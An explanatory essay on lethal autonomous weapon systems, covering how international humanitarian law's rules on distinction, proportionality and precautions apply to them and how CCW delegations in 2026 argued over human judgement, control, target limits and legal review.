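# Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons: limits on targets, area and time, situational awareness and legal review

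## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does the law of war ask of its user?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a warship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where few civilians are present. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects this to change because machine learning lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target in less static surroundings.

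The change matters because the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), puts its duties on people. Someone must tell fighters from civilians, weigh the civilian harm an attack may cause and take precautions against it. When the weapon picks the particular object it strikes, that person may never have seen the object. Governments, lawyers and humanitarian organisations have therefore proposed measures to keep human judgement in the attack. These include limits on what the weapon may strike, and on where, for how long and how often it may strike, as well as supervision by an informed person and legal review before the weapon enters service.

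States discuss these measures in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers weapons liable to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the "expert group", has run them since 2017. It works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. From 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, guided the discussion with the "rolling text", a draft set of elements for an international instrument, which he revised as delegations debated it. He told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had spent thirty days of formal meetings on the task. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States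 block legal rules on AI weapons* that the review conference decided that November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status.

### From activation to strike

One example of an autonomous weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Before launch, someone loads it with a target profile, which is the set of sensor signatures or features that will cause it to strike, such as the emissions of an air-defence radar or the heat and outline of a tank. A person sets whatever limits the weapon offers and activates it. Its sensors then gather data about the ground below, and its software compares the data with the profile. If something matches closely enough, the weapon attacks.

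The profile describes a type of target rather than a particular one. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) puts it, the user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor exactly when or where force will be applied. The target, time and place all depend on what happens to pass in front of the sensors.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine has a very crude target profile, a certain weight on a plate, and whoever lays it has no idea who will step there. When the chair's draft of July 2024 left mines out of its description of autonomous weapons, Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) pointed out that they fit it all the same, though other treaties already deal with them. (Article 36 is an advocacy organisation; it takes its name from the treaty provision on legal review discussed below.)

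A weapon's effects can be hard to predict even when its software is simple. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, considers a weapon that runs entirely on fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y". An engineer can say exactly what such a weapon will do with a given input, but the user still cannot say which inputs it will receive or what will be next to the target at that moment. Machine learning can add uncertainty about how the software gets from input to output, and a weapon that goes on adapting after activation is harder still to predict.

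### Where the definitions draw the line

The most widely used definitions, which Sari compares, agree on the core. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (In military usage, "engage" means to apply force to something.) The ICRC's 2026 definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The expert group's draft of June 2026 also requires the weapon to be able to identify targets. A weapon that a supervisor watches and can stop still counts under all of these definitions, because it can strike without any action by the supervisor.

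The verb "identify" was contentious because a definition that joins three functions with "and" covers only weapons that perform all three, so each added function can exclude some weapons. A state could say, for instance, that its weapon falls outside the definition because its operators did the identifying when they wrote the target profile. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, reports that "identify" was among the most debated points of the week in September 2025, when the chair's text had only "select and engage". His next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, restored the verb and added that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Sari doubts that the choice of verbs can settle much, because a person has always done part of the identifying and selecting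 by choosing the category of target, even with a fully autonomous weapon. Sari would instead base the definition on how operator and system divide the work.

The text that the group adopted in September goes some way in that direction. Shortly before adoption, the chair read two understandings into the record, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. The first is that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of its primary function or what its makers designed it for. The group had considered proposals based on those other criteria and had not adopted them. A drone that a pilot normally flies, but that can also find and attack vehicles by itself in another mode, would seem to fit the description.

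His second point concerned the phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, they have selected the weapon's targets. The weapon is autonomous if they have named only a category and left it to determine which objects in that category to strike. The US directive makes much the same distinction, calling a weapon semi-autonomous when it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

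Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons in this sense. The pilot may be on another continent, but still picks out the target on a screen and decides when to fire. Boulanin and colleagues describe this separation as physical distance. Autonomy adds distance in time and in understanding. Hours or even weeks may pass between the decision to use the weapon and its effect, and the person who decided does not know what the effect will be. The chair's draft of July 2024 explicitly excluded remote-controlled munitions. It also treated as autonomous any weapon that needs "only nominal human input after activation", so a weapon would still have met the definition if a person had to press a button but assessed nothing before doing so. Article 36 welcomed that sentence as a guard against loopholes, but it was no longer in the text by December 2025.

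Armies increasingly use decision-support systems, software that sifts intelligence and produces assessments, predictions or recommended targets for a human staff. An autonomous weapon differs from these systems because it applies force itself, and so, as Sari explains, the law's rules on weapons govern it directly. A headquarters can also use large amounts of data and computing power to find targets, while a munition is limited to what it carries. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will perform the last steps of target selection, such as matching a candidate against a profile, after people or other systems have done the earlier ones.

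### What a commander has to know

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the rules on attacks. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it, but the ICRC's study of customary law lists the core rules as custom. The duties fall on anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, here called the commander.

**Distinction** is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Article 48 states it in general terms, and Articles 51 and 52 forbid directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military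 advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The commander therefore has to know, before an attack, what the object is, what it does for the enemy and what its loss would achieve.

A tank or a radar is a military objective by nature, so it easily meets the first part of the test. A house is a military objective only while enemy troops use it. Because the test depends on the circumstances at the time, the commander also needs to know during the attack whether the target is still a military objective. Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

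**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander therefore has to know who lives, works or travels near the target, what the warhead would do to them, and what the strike would gain. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and weighing them depends on values and on the particular situation. Software can help estimate how far fragments will fly, but Boulanin and colleagues report wide agreement among experts that such calculations are not the proportionality assessment and cannot replace it. The expected civilian harm can also change within minutes as people move.

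**Precautions**, under Article 57, are the steps a commander must take to apply the other two rules. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given to medical vehicles. The commander must also choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that may be expected to cause disproportionate harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the commander to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. These duties apply before the attack. Article 57(2)(b) also applies during it, and requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that the harm would be disproportionate. This duty does little to protect civilians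 unless someone is able to notice the change.

### A weapon released near a road

Suppose a commander looks at drone footage at two in the afternoon and sees six enemy armoured vehicles parked under trees beside a country road. The vehicles are military by nature, no civilians are in sight, and destroying the vehicles would weaken an attack expected that evening. The commander releases a loitering munition with a target profile for tracked armoured vehicles and lets it search an area four kilometres by two for forty minutes. At 2.25 the software detects an object that matches the profile, and the munition dives at it.

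The match may be one of the six vehicles, now out on the road with a bus halted behind it. It may also be an armoured ambulance built on the same hull, or a wreck that burned out a week ago and whose destruction offers no advantage to anyone. In each case the weapon has worked as intended, because it found a tracked armoured vehicle inside the box and within the time allowed. The commander's assessment may have been careful, and right at two o'clock, but it concerned six vehicles under trees. A commander who fires a guided missile at one chosen vehicle can also be wrong, through bad intelligence or because a car comes round the bend, but has at least assessed the object the missile is going to hit.

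In the chair's terms, the commander had a group in mind, a particular formation, but the munition was given a category. Everything in eight square kilometres that fitted the category therefore became a possible target.

Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, or identifying the actual person or object to be struck. At two o'clock the commander could do the first three for enemy armour in general. The software did the fourth at 2.25. Because the duty attaches to the actual object, Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge it when the weapon is activated. By Sari's account, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete verification before launch.

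The commander's duties also depend on when the attack begins. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but this does not settle when an attack begins if the weapon waits for a target. On one view, an attack starts each time the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues prefer to date it from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have found it. On their reading, the commander's attack lasts the whole forty minutes, so the assessment at two o'clock has to cover everything the munition might encounter in that time, and the duty to cancel lasts until the munition strikes or shuts down. It is disputed whether the law then requires human judgement, human control or both.

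### The measures, and where legal review fits

The SIPRI and ICRC report grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Some of the experts there thought that better technology could one day overcome difficulties like those at the roadside, so that a sufficiently capable weapon would need less from its user, while others thought that the law requires people to make judgements however capable the weapon becomes. But both groups accepted three kinds of control as the minimum to expect of users, and Boulanin and colleagues based their classification on these.

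Controls on the weapon's parameters of use are settings and built-in restrictions. They include limits on the types of target, the task, the time and area of operation, and the weapon's effects, as well as mechanisms that deactivate the weapon or make it fail safely. At the roadside, the commander could have drawn the box around the trees and left out the road, or allowed ten minutes instead of forty.

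Controls on the environment apply to the weapon's surroundings, not to the weapon itself. The user releases it only where there are no civilians, or keeps them away while it operates, for example by closing the road. These controls overlap with the first kind. Boulanin and colleagues list limits on time and area among the weapon's parameters in their summary, but discuss them under the environment in their legal analysis. Both classifications make sense, because the limit is a setting on the weapon, but its value is that it reduces the part of the environment whose condition the commander has to know and predict.

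The remaining kind relies on interaction between person and machine. Someone supervises the weapon while it operates and can intervene. With a video link and an abort command, a supervisor might have seen the bus at 2.25 and called off the munition, if there had been enough time.

These controls address different failures. Closing the road protects the bus but not the ambulance. A shorter search leaves less time for things to change, but it does not help with the wreck, which was there from the start. Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat the controls as a combination, in which one may have to make up for a weakness in another. Where targets stand among civilians and conditions change quickly, for example, they would have the user add real-time supervision to limits on time and space. The expert group's draft of December 2025 likewise listed limits on types of target, duration, geographical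 scope and number of engagements, together with timely deactivation and a responsible chain of command.

Legal review comes earlier than any of these. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon and its expected uses, but they cannot know the circumstances of each future attack. Their review can help a state find out which controls the weapon will need and whether the weapon allows them. For instance, they might approve a munition for use at sea but not in towns, or require an abort link before the army buys it. Boulanin and colleagues similarly recommend that states consider the criteria for human control during research, development and acquisition. The December draft also called for a new review whenever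 a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which matters for weapons whose software changes often.

That draft said states "should" conduct reviews. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates that parties to the Protocol are already legally obliged to conduct them. Before the report was adopted in September, Türkiye, which is not a party, made the reservation that each state is to conduct the reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

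## Does the law require human judgement, human control or both?

Additional Protocol I does not mention human control, and states disagree about whether its rules imply a duty to keep it. The two phrases usually used to discuss the question began as policy. The first version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The advocacy organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. The American phrase is about a decision and leaves open how much judgement is appropriate, while the campaigners' phrase is also about the weapon. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in September 2026 that users must adequately understand the system and sufficiently limit its operation and effects, according to a transcript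 of the talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

These unofficial transcripts come from speech-recognition software and contain errors, so they are more reliable for a delegation's argument than for its exact words. In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Sweden recalled that "meaningful human control" had received broad support for many years. For Sweden and many other states, the later phrase "human judgment and control" was already a compromise.

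### The case for a requirement

The argument starts from the fact that human beings and states, not machines, have obligations under the law, as Mali reminded the expert group in September.

Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" requires evaluation. So does deciding whether a precaution is "feasible", which the CCW's protocol on mines defines as practicable in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. In the roadside example, no instrument could measure whether it was feasible to wait for another drone pass, because that depended on how soon the enemy would move and how much traffic the road carried. Pakistan wrote in a paper on military AI that IHL "relies fundamentally on human judgment, discretion, and context-sensitive decision-making". Sri Lanka went further and told the expert group that machines cannot do the reasoning that proportionality and distinction involve.

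A commander has to evaluate the expected effect of an attack, and so needs some understanding of what the weapon will do. The ICRC bases its argument on this step. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, it said that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules already require users to "anticipate, direct and limit" those effects. It agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Norway added that people must not only exercise judgement but also be able to apply the result to the system.

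The argument proves less than some of its supporters want, because a duty can bind a person who doesn't perform every step. A commander who approves an air strike relies on analysts they have never met, satellite pictures and software that estimates blast, and still answers for the decision. But somebody must know enough about the weapon's likely effects to be able to answer for them. The argument is stronger for proportionality, since weighing civilian lives against a military advantage is not something a sensor could measure. Even there, the claim that no machine can do this is about present technology, and it leaves open whether the law would forbid delegation to a machine that could.

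### The case that control is only a means

Israel asked the group to focus on the legal outcome that IHL requires rather than the decision-making process a state uses to reach it. It saw judgement and control as possible ways to support compliance, not as a separate rule. Australia likewise called them a means to comply with IHL, not a distinct legal obligation. The United States described control and human judgement as components of compliance that should not become legal standards, and noted that armed forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades.

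Türkiye made the narrower argument that custom does not yet support a freestanding duty of human control. A customary rule needs consistent state practice and a shared belief that the law requires that practice, and Türkiye considers neither sufficiently developed. That seems right, if only because so many of the states present denied holding such a belief. But it does not answer the ICRC, which derives a requirement of control over effects from existing rules and does not claim a separate custom.

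IHL judges an attack by what the attacker could expect, so the view that it regulates outcomes is too strong if taken literally. An attack may be unlawful because the expected harm was excessive, even if it happens to kill nobody. It may also be lawful despite killing many civilians, if nobody could have known about them. Article 57 is largely a list of things to do before and during an attack, so it regulates the process to that extent.

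The American version is easier to defend. The United States accepts that the rules on attacks require people to make certain judgements in good faith, on the information available at the time, but leaves states to decide how to put those judgements into effect. It named three measures as always necessary under those rules: a responsible chain of command and control, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How much of each is required would depend on what is feasible. This is close to the ICRC's control over effects, though the United States refuses to call it a standard. Denmark's position lay between the two. It found no explicit rule on human judgement and control in IHL, but held that using an autonomous weapon in compliance with IHL always requires some human involvement.

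Most sides agree that the law places duties on humans. They disagree about how specific a person's judgement must be, how much the person must foresee, and whether the person must still be able to act on that judgement once the weapon is active.

### Must a person verify each object?

The duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) might require a person to check each object an autonomous weapon is about to strike. Or it might be enough for a person to validate the target profile and let the weapon match objects to it.

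Sari gives several reasons for attaching the duty to the actual object. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which condenses the argument of his working paper, he points out that "verify" takes a specific object, and that the ICRC's draft rules of 1958 required an objective both to belong to a category of recognised military importance and to be "duly identified". Under Norway's military manual, a planned attack is expected to find "the right person". In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the particular object attacked. Mobile rocket launchers are military by nature, but Sari notes that this does not establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

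Sari concludes that the machine has to perform part of the verification, because nobody can check an object that the weapon has not yet found, and nothing in the article reserves the task for people. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The munition can then search an area without anyone knowing where a radar is. It compares the signals it detects with the library, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari would allow a state to delegate a task in this way only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did.

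According to Sari, the ICRC holds that determinations of lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes", so users must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. Sari objects that gathering information and assessing its reliability are already part of verification and mix fact with law, so the ICRC cannot leave the technical work to machines and reserve the legal work for people. He also finds the position inconsistent, because the ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack where feasible, and after activation only the machine is there to do this. He argues that if a person must make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because the particular target emerges only afterwards. The ICRC does not accept that result,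 since it proposes to ban only unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and to restrict the others.

This last step does not always hold. A commander with good grounds to believe that anything able to trigger the weapon in a given area is a military objective has, in a real sense, verified the target, even without knowing which object the weapon will hit. Article 57 requires what is feasible, not certainty. A warship's gun set to fire only at incoming missiles, far out at sea, comes close to this case. The ICRC's position is therefore coherent, but only where the limits on targets, place and time are tight enough for the commander to know what could trigger the weapon. Sari himself describes the limits that the ICRC proposes as the conditions under which such an assessment could be realistic. The commander in the roadside case did not have this knowledge, having looked at six vehicles when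 an ambulance and a wreck could also trigger the weapon.

Sari's own solution also leaves a gap. A match shows that an object has the features in the profile, but those features are proxies for the ones that matter in law, as he acknowledges of one Israeli guided weapon. The Harpy uses a good proxy, radar transmission, because transmitting is what makes an air-defence radar worth attacking. A tracked hull is a worse proxy. If an ambulance matches the profile, the software has worked as designed, but nobody has verified the target. Validating the profile is therefore not enough. A person also needs reason to believe that, in the place and during the hours the weapon operates, a match is good evidence of the target's legal status.

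Czechia accepted that technical systems may recognise and classify objects using predefined parameters, but said that people must assess the conditions under which a category of target may be attacked and decide whether to use the system in the particular operation. Israel wanted a looser rule. It objected to a draft sentence that could be read as requiring a human determination for each use, arguing that people can also exercise judgement through measures they put in place beforehand.

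Proportionality makes the problem harder, because a commander may know that everything in the area that fits the target profile is military but not whether civilians will be nearby. Human Rights Watch (2025) concludes that the user must decide at the time of a specific attack, "not long before", whether the harm is excessive. Sari agrees that nobody can complete the assessment at activation, and sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could return the decision to an operator, which he considers self-defeating because it slows the attack. Software could make the assessment, but it is widely agreed that current systems can't do this. Or the weapon could break off whenever it might harm a civilian or damage a civilian object. This third option is the least technically demanding, but it would prevent the weapon from attacking a tank beside a barn.

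The dispute over verification is a legal dispute about what a treaty provision means, and a court could in principle settle it. How much delay an army will accept so that a person can look at the target before an attack is a policy choice. The two questions can't be fully separated because the duty is to do what is "feasible", and an army that buys weapons without a video link has made it infeasible for a person to look at the target first.

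### Must the user be able to foresee the effects?

The chair's draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack could not be "anticipated and limited as required by IHL" in the circumstances. On 2 September 2026 Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated". According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that Article 51 of the Protocol refers only to limiting effects. Israel said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected civilian harm using the information reasonably available before the attack, and does not make a weapon's lawfulness depend on whether its effects can be anticipated. Unexpected things happen in every battle, and Israel thought a rule that ignored this would be impossible to apply.

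Austria found the objection hard to understand and answered that the prohibition had long been in the text, that no delegation had questioned it, and that it fully reflected existing obligations. The claim that no delegation had questioned it is doubtful, since Israel and the United States both told the same meeting that they had raised concerns about the paragraph before. To support its legal claim, Austria pointed to the basic principles of IHL but did not say how the requirement follows from them.

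Pakistan's delegation reasoned that people can judge whether an attack will be lawful from its anticipated effects only if they can anticipate how the system will behave, and that this judgement means little unless the system then consistently behaves that way. Singapore, discussing a neighbouring paragraph, defended the word "anticipated", arguing that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested the wording "reasonably anticipated".

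Israel is right that Article 51(4) does not mention anticipation; it prohibits the use of means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires. Israel is also right that an unforeseen result does not by itself make an attack unlawful, but few of its opponents seem to have claimed otherwise. A requirement that effects can be anticipated can mean only that the commander must be able to make a reasonable estimate of them, without having to foresee what actually happens. The proportionality rule already presupposes that commanders can make such an estimate, since it requires comparing the harm that "may be expected" with the advantage "anticipated".

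The two sides would disagree about a weapon so opaque that a diligent commander learns almost nothing about what it will do. If the duty is only to make a reasonable assessment on the available information, the commander has arguably fulfilled it and may use the weapon. The duty would then become easier to meet the less anyone could find out about a weapon, which is hardly the purpose of a rule for protecting civilians. Deleting "anticipated" would still leave some restriction on such a weapon, because effects that nobody can foresee are usually hard to limit as well. But a munition confined to eight square kilometres and forty minutes has limits of a sort, even if its user has no idea what it will hit inside them. Under Austria's reading, the munition could not be used in that state of ignorance. That seems the better reading of the law as it stands, provided that "anticipated" means reasonably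 anticipated.

The law sets no numerical threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. Israel was prepared to accept that an autonomous weapon should work in a "sufficiently" predictable way. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Any threshold states choose will depend largely on policy and engineering.

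### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"?

On 11 August 2026, the chair circulated suggested amendments to his draft, according to the United Nations transcript of the session's opening. One changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". He said a number of delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". Israel, which had objected to the old phrase, thought that reading it as a single concept could lead people to infer a duty of continuous human control while the weapon operates.

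Pakistan opposed the change and defined both terms. It said judgement "determines what IHL requires" and control "is how that judgment is made effective". People exercise control when they bound the area, limit the duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. On these definitions judgement has to come first, because people must decide what the law requires before they can use control to carry it out. Pakistan also worried that "control" without "human" before it would suggest that a machine could control itself.

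The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may need, and Finland pointed out that a weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack. Egypt had reason to fear that a state could then call a system compliant because of its technical controls alone, with human judgement as an afterthought. Still, everyone in this exchange could accept a timer that shuts a munition down after forty minutes, because a person chose the time limit. The difficult case is a weapon that determines without human input when to abort or where to search next, and whose user considers this sufficient control.

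The chair's next sentence partly excluded that case by specifying that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". But it added the condition "provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL, which may have mattered more than the change of order. Pakistan read this as a condition that a state could meet in advance by determining in good faith that the use would be lawful, however little anyone could do to constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway and Austria had the same concern. The United States and Israel disliked the condition for the opposite reason, because they did not think the law requires a specific determination.

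Ireland proposed a replacement which stated that constant direct control was not necessary, but required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Ireland wanted to prevent one decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Singapore replied that people could not retain this capacity in air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it back, and Germany suggested dropping the reference to the whole operation. Norway understood the sentence to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that moment. It did not read the sentence as requiring constant control.

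Pakistan described the remaining difference as one between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act. If the roadside munition had no radio link and the law required only care, a commander who assessed the scene diligently at two o'clock would have done everything necessary, even though the bus arrived at 2.25. If the law required capacity, the commander should have used a weapon that someone could call off, or set limits so tight that nobody would need to.

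Existing law does not fully support Ireland's position. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can recall, despite the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But a shell lands soon after someone decides to fire it. The comparison with artillery is weaker for a munition that searches for forty minutes or a system that waits for weeks, because the facts have far more time to change. In such cases, the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons may require a commander who has a recallable munition to use it. This legal constraint depends on which weapons are available, and it is weaker than a rule that every autonomous weapon must preserve the capacity to cancel an attack.

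### Restating the law or adding to it

Some of the disputes over wording were about the group's purpose. Ireland complained that several delegations had reduced nearly every paragraph to the bare minimum, and insisted that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland's position had a precedent in the CCW's own amended protocol on mines. As the ICRC observed, the protocol restates general rules in one article and adds specific prohibitions and restrictions in the next four. It also contains engineering requirements. For instance, no more than a tenth of the anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within thirty days. That number can't be deduced from the principle of distinction, and states agreed on it because they thought the general principle was not enough for that weapon.

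A state can therefore accept that IHL contains no separate duty of human control and still want a treaty to create one. Türkiye said it fully agreed with human control as a policy but denied that it was established law. South Korea wanted the group neither to settle for the minimum nor to aim beyond the maximum in every paragraph. These disagreements are about what the law should be, so interpreting Article 57 will not resolve them.

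By September there was little dispute over constant direct control. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding it when it called the word "indirectly" a loophole and asked for real-time control, though it too recognised the practical difficulties and welcomed a compromise. On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted a text that kept the new order of words, Türkiye put on record its understanding that references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC could accept both points and still maintain that existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects.

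## What does limiting the targets achieve?

A commander has less to foresee if fewer things can trigger an autonomous weapon. The ICRC has argued since 2021 for two limits of this kind. One would let autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. The other would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) has draft wording for both limits, neither of which is binding. For objects, states would ensure that use "is restricted to military objectives by nature", a limit the chair's draft no longer included by then. For people, states would not develop or use a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people in some other way. This ban depends on what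 sets the weapon off, so a munition that dives at tanks would still be allowed, although it may kill the crew.

### Objects that stay military

The user of an autonomous weapon assesses the target at activation, but the strike comes later, and the target's legal status may change in between. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore argues for limiting targets to those whose status will probably stay the same. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that is a military objective while it takes soldiers to the front. The bus becomes civilian again when it returns to its normal route, even though its shape, heat and speed have not changed.

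Objects that are military only through their purpose are harder still to describe in a target profile. A bridge may become a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it, but someone has to work out the enemy's intentions to know that. Additional Protocol I requires that an object that normally serves civilians be presumed civilian when there is doubt about its use. A profile can't record that doubt, only how closely an object resembles something such as a bus.

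Objects that are military objectives by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC compares a weapon that targets a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel with one that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but the second could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The ICRC claims only that the restriction lowers the risk. It can't claim more, because the munition in the roadside example complied with the restriction and could still hit the ambulance or the wreck. It complied because its profile covered tracked armoured vehicles. An object's nature is good evidence that it contributes to the enemy's military action, but weaker evidence that destroying that particular object at that moment would achieve anything.

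### What real target profiles contain

The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition in Sari's example, is close to the ideal case. *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), lists a seeker that covers a wide range of radio frequencies. The sensor itself helps limit the targets, because a bus or a wounded soldier emits no radar signal for the seeker to home in on, however badly the software performs. The munition could still mistake other transmitters, such as the radar of a merchant ship or an airport, for air defences, and it depends on its library of signals to tell them apart.

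A radar crew can defeat this seeker by switching off the radar. IAI responded with a smaller munition that adds a second seeker, a camera that works in visible and infrared light. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search for and engagement of stationary and moving "targets of all types", whether or not they emit. This has obvious military value, but the camera can also detect civilian objects such as buses. The older weapon's target limit was partly physical, but when the newer one uses its camera, the limit depends on what the operator has loaded and how well the software recognises it.

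The SPICE-250, a gliding bomb from another Israeli company, Rafael, also uses a camera to recognise targets. It has a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 100 kilometres. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Gideon Weiss, a marketing manager at Rafael, explained that users load three-dimensional models of the targets before the flight. Deep-learning software, which finds patterns in example data, compares the camera's images with the features it has learned, and separates a convoy of interest from vehicles it has learned to ignore. According to AIN's *Spice-250 Gets AI Update* (2019), the pilot assigns the bomb a type of target as the aircraft nears the release point. If the pilot assigns only a type, the bomb has to find the individual vehicle itself.

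Weiss said the customer decides how high the recognition probability must be. An air force that limits the bomb to tanks must therefore also decide how much like a tank something has to look, and two air forces that announce the same restriction could put very different vehicles at risk. Weiss said the customer also decides on the second target if the bomb can't find the first, though automatic selection of a second target was then only a possible upgrade.

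### Ten tanks and some traffic

The danger to civilians also depends on how many of them the weapon encounters. Suppose an autonomous weapon that can strike repeatedly has a target profile for tanks, and strikes 90% of the tanks and 2% of the civilian vehicles it encounters. These figures are invented. In each of the following cases it encounters ten tanks, so it strikes 0.90 × 10 = 9 of them on average. The share of its strikes that are wrong is the number of civilian vehicles struck divided by all vehicles struck.

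| Civilian vehicles met | Civilian vehicles struck | All vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.2 ÷ 9.2 = about 2% |
| 200 | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | 13 | 4 ÷ 13 = about 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 | 49 | 40 ÷ 49 = about 82% |

All three rows describe the same weapon with the same target limit. It spares 98% of the civilian vehicles each time, but on the busiest road most of the vehicles it destroys are civilian. This is a base-rate effect. When targets are rare enough, even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true finds. The civilian share of the vehicles destroyed depends on the ratio of tanks to civilian vehicles, so it is 82% for one tank among 200 civilian vehicles and for ten among 2,000. That share rises if the tanks drive away and the traffic stays.

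Better recognition helps, but to bring the share of wrong strikes on the busiest road down to the 2% in the first row, the weapon could strike only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, instead of one in 50. Requiring a stricter match would also make the weapon miss more tanks. If it cut the strikes to 60% of tanks and 0.5% of civilian vehicles, the weapon would hit six tanks and ten civilian vehicles on that road, and 63% of its strikes would still be wrong.

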